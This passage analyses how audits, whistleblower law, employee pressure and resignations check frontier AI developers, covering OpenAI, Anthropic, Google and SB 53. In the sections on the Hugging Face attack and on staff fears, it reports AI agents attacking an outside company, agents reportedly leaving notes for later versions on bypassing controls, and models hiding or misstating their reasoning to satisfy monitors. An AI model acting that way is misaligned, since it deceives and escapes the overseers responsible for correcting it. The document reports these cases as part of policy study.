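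An audit can also give false comfort. METR said the practices it used in its 2025 pilot review of Anthropic would not withstand a developer that tried to game the process. An auditor might also correctly certify that a company followed a framework that was too weak to prevent a disaster, and most people would hear only that the company had passed. Legislators could reduce that danger by requiring each audit to state what the auditor was not allowed to examine. The reviewers at OpenAI did this voluntarily, which is how outsiders know that nobody independent had judged the company's response.

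## Employees who disclose broken commitments

Employees are there when someone skips a test or switches off a safeguard, while an outside reviewer might spend only a few weeks inside a company, so sometimes only an employee can tell outsiders that the company broke a commitment. Insiders have exposed several apparent lapses at OpenAI since 2024, though usually too late for anyone to prevent them.

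### From what an employee knows to someone who can act

Suppose an engineer finds that her employer has released a model without a safeguard that the company's framework requires for any model with high cyber capability. She may not know whether the model reached that threshold, because a few senior people make that decision. Her confidentiality agreement probably covers the logs and test results that would prove a violation.

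An employee who believes a release broke her company's published safety plan could tell her manager, but he may have approved the release. The company's internal reporting channel may lead to executives who also approved it. A government agency could investigate, but it may not understand the evidence, and it may have no power to act if the company broke no law. A journalist could publish the story within days, but the law rarely protects an employee who talks to one.

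### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also barred employees from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign even though he had nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

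Vox reported the terms that May. Within about a week, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from the promise. The coverage almost certainly caused this reversal, since Sam Altman apologised for the terms in response to it.

In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to:

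- drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts
- support a culture of open criticism
- not punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because employees would decide for themselves when the other channels had failed.

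The insiders who complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission in July objected to OpenAI's severance terms as well as its confidentiality agreements. The commission's rules bar companies from preventing people from reporting possible violations to it. Senator Chuck Grassley then wrote to OpenAI about whether it was silencing staff, according to the Portland Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). The commission does not appear to have announced any action.

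Insiders also disclosed two specific lapses that year. One was a test of GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing in India in 2022, before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft first denied the test, then admitted it after a former OpenAI employee spoke out, according to *Letter from Sen. Warren and Rep. Trahan to Sam Altman*. The case is well documented because of that admission, which came more than a year after the test.

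The other case was the testing of GPT-4o. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests to meet a May release date despite employees' concerns, undermining its promises to the White House. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The report prompted questions from senators, but the model had already been out for two months.

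### What companies changed

OpenAI and later Anthropic published the whistleblowing policies that the Future of Life Institute looks for in its index. In its 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

The institute surveys companies about these policies, but their answers show which written rules exist and little about what happens to someone who uses them.

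### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 protects employees differently depending on their jobs and what they report. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains how the act works with the state's older whistleblower law.

| What the employee reports | Who has protection | To whom they can report it |
|---|---|---|
| A violation of SB 53, such as breaking the framework or misleading the public about it | Any employee | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate |
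| A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law | "Covered employees" only | The attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate |
| Either of these, disclosed to the press or an outside safety group | Nobody explicitly | None |

A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. All employees need only "reasonable cause to believe" what they report. For example, if an OpenAI engineer had agreed with the Midas Project about GPT-5.3-Codex, she could have taken her evidence to the attorney general even if her reading of the framework was wrong.

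The statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, prohibits a frontier developer from using a contract to stop a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. OpenAI's old exit terms would therefore be much riskier to use today.

Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee monthly on the investigation and give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of reports and responses (Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025)). The summaries could help a warning reach officers and directors even if a manager wants to ignore it. But the act doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify who made a report, which may be easy if only a few people knew about the problem.

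An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, ask a court for a temporary order and recover attorney's fees if she wins. Once she shows that her report contributed to her firing, the company must prove that it would have fired her anyway. This is a big advantage for her because the company holds most of the evidence about its motives.

The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, a hundredth of the maximum for breaking a framework. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes.

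### Who the law leaves out

Critics say legislators weakened these protections just before passing them. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility, and according to a California Assembly analysis, they removed contractors altogether. AI companies often use contractors to attack their models in search of flaws, so the act doesn't protect some of the people most likely to notice a missing safeguard. It also excludes outside evaluators.

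The number of employees the law leaves out depends on how courts read "covered employee". The term could mean only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks, or it could include anyone who works on information security, because theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. The Institute for Law & AI thinks it probably covers most employees whose work relates to safety. The institute also sees an advantage in the limit, since the people who manage these risks are likely to make better-informed reports.

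Every employee can report a violation of the act, which is the strongest reply to the critics. But an engineer outside the safety team would still have to work out whether a danger she saw violated the act. If she reported one that didn't, she could lose her job and have no remedy under the act.

### When dangerous conduct is legal

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. Before 2026, a developer in California usually broke no law by skipping a safeguard it had promised, so an engineer who reported it might not have been protected.

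SB 53 narrowed this gap by making a company's framework binding, so any employee can now report a broken promise as a violation. Vague wording weakens this protection as well as the attorney general's case. If the framework says only that the company "may consider" a safeguard, an employee who sees the company skip it probably has nothing illegal to report.

The act still leaves a large gap in protection. A covered employee who reports a danger that breaks no law must have reason to think it could cause harm on the scale of the act's definition of catastrophic risk, and that harm is hard to estimate for a model that nobody has used yet.

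Many serious safety concerns also fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that retaliation is very hard to prove in such a case. Her concerns probably did not meet the definition, so she would have needed to show that she had reported something she reasonably believed was illegal.

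New York protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger is not catastrophic. Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would apply a similar standard nationally. He introduced it in May 2025 with senators from both parties, and it was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Under the bill, workers could report dangers to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay.

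In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time covering contractors as well. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for such laws, considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects more people, including contractors, former employees, and whistleblowers' relatives who could suffer retaliation. It has applied explicitly to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It also protects some public disclosures, such as those made when an authority has failed to act on a report or when the public faces imminent danger. But member states enforce these protections through their own laws, which probably do little for an engineer employed in San Francisco. Because the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, the engineer would also have to connect a broken promise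 to a breach of the act.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries this account from The New York Times, which saw the messages.

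The emails are good evidence that executives received a warning and chose speed. They make it harder to accept OpenAI's explanation that it lacked monitoring because it had underestimated its model. That explanation could still be true, since executives may have dismissed the warning because they thought the models were less capable than they were. It is unclear whether the employees were worried about the same tests that later led to the attack.

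In late October, OpenAI said that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). This suggests that acting on the warning could have made a real difference, but OpenAI built those monitors after the attack, when it knew what to look for.

SB 53 probably would not have helped these two employees much, because they had already reported the problem to people with the power to fix it. The law requires a company to send its directors summaries of reports made through its anonymous channel, but an ordinary email to an executive may never reach the board. An agency that could order monitoring would have been more useful, but California had none.

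Other insider accounts are weaker evidence. An anonymous OpenAI insider said that "related incidents have been happening for a while" and allegedly described agents leaving notes for future versions of themselves on how to bypass the company's controls. The newsletter attacksurfaceai repeated these claims second-hand. OpenAI later admitted that it had noticed irregular activity in May, which is consistent with the claims but doesn't confirm the details.

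Reports about the missing monitoring led Representative Greg Casar to ask OpenAI in August whether it ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it did not monitor by default (Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Oversight Letter to OpenAI*). OpenAI replied on 31 August without mentioning the two employees' warnings, which became public a month later. Casar could not compel OpenAI to answer his questions because he was a member of the minority party in the House.

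California's attorney general issued a subpoena in the same week that The New York Times published its report. The timing is only weak evidence that the report prompted him, because OpenAI had already disclosed many other incidents. That week, OpenAI also announced that it had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to misbehaviour by its agents.

### The researchers OpenAI fired

Around the same time, OpenAI fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Constantin reports that the company had checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face attack.

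OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and denied that the firings were about safety concerns. It said the three had violated its policies on sensitive information, but did not describe the violations in detail. The researchers said their dealings with outsiders had never gone beyond their jobs. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's part of the investigation, said he was told he was being fired for how he communicated with METR (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Balesni said he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes (Koch, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, 2026).

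It is too early to call the employees OpenAI fired whistleblowers. Nobody has shown that they disclosed a broken commitment, and Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has good reason to protect. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI as saying that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety groups and that there probably shouldn't be one. Employees can't always judge which details would help an attacker, so a government agency is a safer recipient than an outside group, provided it has staff who can understand the details.

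Still, the firings may discourage others from speaking, as the three researchers feared. Suppose ten people know that safeguard X is missing, and each independently has a 5% chance of telling someone outside. The chance that at least one does is:

*1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%*

If seeing colleagues lose their jobs cuts each person's chance to 2%, this falls to:

*1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%*

If a disclosure has a 40% chance of leading to a ruling against the developer, the loss needed to deter it from skipping X to save $20 million would rise from about $125 million to more than $270 million. These invented numbers illustrate how a developer could weaken outside enforcement without changing its framework.

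On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They also asked what the three researchers had shared and why it justified firing them, and set a deadline of 13 November. They had no power to enforce the deadline or reinstate anyone.

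## Employees who press collectively or resign

Employees can press their company to change course even when it has broken no promise or law, because the company depends on their work. Staff have twice made the leaders of a major AI developer back down this way, at Google and at OpenAI. In 2026 employees spoke out across several companies at once, but it is harder to show that they changed what any of those companies did.

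### Where the leverage comes from

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and most of them could quickly find a job at a rival. A company that loses one has to recruit a replacement and wait for that person to learn its systems, while a competitor may gain the former employee's experience.

Take the hypothetical developer that saves $20 million a year by skipping safeguard X. If each experienced researcher who resigns costs it $5 million in recruitment and lost time, four resignations cancel the saving:

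*4 × $5 million = $20 million*

Outside enforcement depends on a ruling against the developer, but researchers can leave without waiting for one.

Researchers also have some influence when they choose an employer. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He doesn't name the practices or the companies, and he benefits if readers believe the account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite a practice mainly to show that they fit Anthropic's culture, which would mislead rivals about how much the practice matters.

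Pressure works best when many employees act together, ask for something specific and could realistically leave. A company can replace one critic much more easily than half a team. Staff can tell whether a specific demand has been met, which is difficult if they only asked for "more caution".

**Unvested equity** makes leaving expensive because employees receive these shares only by staying, often over four years. Someone with an $8 million grant that vests evenly over four years gives up $6 million by leaving after the first. OpenAI's old exit agreements put even vested equity at risk. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, which should eventually make it easier for its staff to sell their vested shares, but they still lose their unvested shares if they quit.

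**Belief in the mission** can also keep employees from leaving. Shaya Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic until about August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he argues that employees who think Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good can justify compromises on safety that keep it ahead. He adds that few people leave. When one does, the remaining colleagues can usually carry on the work.

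AI may weaken employees' position further. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude was writing the large majority of the code added to the company's codebase, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). A company has less reason to fear a resignation if AI agents can take over the work. For a while, AI could also strengthen employees' position, because a researcher who directs many agents gets more done and is harder to replace. That advantage will disappear if the agents stop needing direction.

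### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google agreed to help the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage as part of Project Maven. The following April, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned.

In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew its Pentagon contract. It then published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms. The employees' protest almost certainly caused this reversal, because Google had been defending the work and gave it up within weeks of the resignations. But the contract, which could have led to larger ones, was tiny compared with Google's revenue. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir.

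In February 2025, less than seven years after making the pledge, Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments that share their values. Google had also become less tolerant of protest, and in 2024 it fired about 50 employees over demonstrations against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

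In 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist pressure from the American military to loosen limits on its use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Google's staff were again asking for the kind of protection they had won in 2018. The company had made them a promise then, but they had no way to stop executives from deleting it later.

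### The revolt at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which controlled the company, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. It said he had not been consistently candid with the directors. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft had said it would hire them.

Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Microsoft and other investors had also pressed for this, but the employees' threat was probably decisive, since the directors risked controlling a company with almost no staff.

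OpenAI's employees had strong leverage in this case because nearly all of them took part, their demand was definite, and another employer was ready to hire them. Equity usually discourages protest, but here it encouraged it, because the crisis endangered a deal in which employees were about to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion.

**Employees can use their leverage to weaken a check on the company as well as to strengthen one.** The directors had not accused Altman of breaking a particular safety promise, so the staff who backed him weren't necessarily opposing caution. But they defeated the only body with the formal power to remove him. If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee blocked the release of a very valuable model, it might face a similar revolt.

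### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They say society may need more time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

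The letter's only request is that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The signatories didn't ask any company to slow AI down, though many people took the letter as a call to do so. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to wanted the option of a slowdown, not an immediate pause.

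akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Mowshowitz quotes estimates of the share of each company's staff who signed, based on slightly later signatory counts and staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Estimated share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
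| Google | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate |
| Others | 18 | No estimate |

Google's percentage is probably too high because it compares signatories from all of Google with the staff of Google DeepMind alone. By the next day the total number of signatories had reached 1,224.

Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed the petition, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Anthropic said it supported the petition. OpenAI agreed that the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 凤凰网's *1100名AI巨头员工联名上书，要求美国放慢AI发展速度* (2026).

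A letter that the chief executive is happy to sign puts little pressure on the company. The signatories asked only the government to act, and none of them threatened to leave. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the letter was "softpedaling" the danger. Mowshowitz replies that the wording was deliberately cautious so that people who disagreed about the size of the risk could all sign it. He is probably right, but the Google employees who signed the Maven letter asked their own employer to give something up, so they could tell whether it had.

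Some critics suspected the signatories of exaggerating AI's power to promote their products or to obtain rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed, rejects this in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), writing that everyone he knows on the list is sincere. Their sincerity is easy to believe, since most of them had little to gain personally, but it doesn't commit their employers to anything.

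In a post that Fortune (2026) reported on 2 September, Anthropic mentioned that many of its employees had signed the letter, and promised to explain "in the coming weeks" how it would help to coordinate the pace of development. This is the clearest public sign that Anthropic's leaders had the letter in mind when they discussed slowing down.

### Researchers who resigned

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He warned that the world was in peril from AI and several other crises, and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He did not accuse the company of breaking a specific commitment.

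The resignation that attracted the most attention was that of Jacob Coxon, who did not work on safety. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He signed the July letter and quit six weeks later, on 8 September. In his post, reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build AI that improves itself.

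*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. When he left Anthropic, he left the industry altogether rather than join a rival.

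Pretraining researchers may have more leverage than safety researchers. A company that loses a safety researcher can often still release its next model on time, with less safety work done on it, but it may have no next model to release if enough pretraining researchers leave.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day but stayed in his job. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, says these endorsements from current staff are the main difference from earlier resignations.

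Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development (Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how the chief executives of frontier developers were calling for a slowdown within a week. One of them, Amodei, made the case in an essay.

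Amodei's essay was probably already in preparation when Coxon resigned, since Anthropic had by then announced that it would soon say more about pacing. The resignation may have affected the essay's timing or tone, and it certainly gave the essay a larger audience.

Zarkesh's reasons had more to do with changing commitments. He writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable. He was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before the company would risk falling behind.

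### Staff who fear their own companies' models

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it to satisfy monitors. Several of the people feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

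These sources were anonymous, and Mills does not say how many employees share their view. They disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the company.

Keeping a model internal would satisfy employees whose main worry is public misuse, but it would offer less protection against a model that escapes or deceives its developer. Outsiders would also learn less, since SB 53 would not require a transparency report on the model. Anthropic similarly told Axios that a model isn't safe just because it stays internal. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

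### Whether staff pressure delayed Anthropic's training run

Six days after the Axios report, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his main reasons, which were to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. He says no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay.

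The Axios report can't have caused the delays to pretraining. An Anthropic spokesperson had already mentioned them in replying to Mills, and the run was due to start that month. But the employees Mills spoke to may have raised the same worries inside the company much earlier. The table sets out what evidence would show that they made a difference.

| Evidence that would point to staff pressure | What is public |
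|---|---|
| Staff asked for a delay before executives decided on one | Some insiders wanted to stop training, but it is unclear when they said so. The July letter asked for no delay |
| Executives discussed staff objections when they made the decision | No messages or minutes |
| Researchers resigned, or threatened to, over this training run | No known case. Coxon and Zarkesh objected to the company's general course |
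| Executives gave staff concerns as a reason | Amodei cites security and alignment |
| Other explanations fit poorly | Several fit well |

Anthropic's policy already called for ambitious security work, because the company had met its threshold for automated AI research. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind the three state AI laws had urged developers to agree immediately on a framework for pacing their work. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before the announcement, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, so it also had more to lose from a security failure.

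Readers of StanislavKrym's post suggested less flattering possibilities. One asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another noted that OpenAI's own safety problems had slowed it that autumn, so Anthropic would have lost less by waiting.

Staff pressure may have contributed to Anthropic's decision to delay a training run, but no public evidence shows that it did. The best circumstantial evidence is that Anthropic, the company that delayed a run without an incident forcing it to, also had the largest share of employees sign the July letter. But Amodei, its chief executive, signed the letter too, and a company whose chief executive and staff share the same fears might delay a run without any pressure from staff. At Google in 2018, by contrast, employees demanded the end of a contract that executives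 were still defending, and got it.

Even if employees did cause the delay, they may have gained very little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates for the AI Futures Project that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is low because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since a company can lose much of its lead through a delay that does little to slow AI progress. The delay could also be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the time to protect the new model's weights before there is anything to steal.

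### Whether resigning removes the people most likely to object

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that an organisation can get worse when the members who care most about its quality are the first to leave. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 researchers would object to skipping a safeguard. Ten of them resign, and the company hires ten replacements, only one of whom would object:

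*20 − 10 + 1 = 11*

If a protest needs 15 objectors to be hard to ignore, the resignations have left too few for the next one to succeed. The shortage could grow over time, because people who share the leavers' worries may stop applying.

Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had taken a back seat to products. He then joined Anthropic. His move strengthened safety research at a rival, but it may have weakened internal opposition at OpenAI, which lost a senior critic who could have argued against later decisions.

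The argument against resigning is weaker if the objectors were having no effect before they left. A threat to resign also has little effect if nobody ever carries it out. People who leave can speak more freely, and some go on to scrutinise the industry full time. Steven Adler, for example, a former OpenAI employee, co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards. Coxon's resignation also seems to have encouraged remaining colleagues to say publicly what they thought.

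A quiet resignation probably weakens internal opposition the most, because the company loses an objector and nobody outside learns why. Employees could keep more of their leverage by agreeing in advance to leave together if the company makes a specific decision, such as releasing a model without a promised safeguard. Until then, they could argue against that decision from inside, and executives would know roughly what they would lose by making it.
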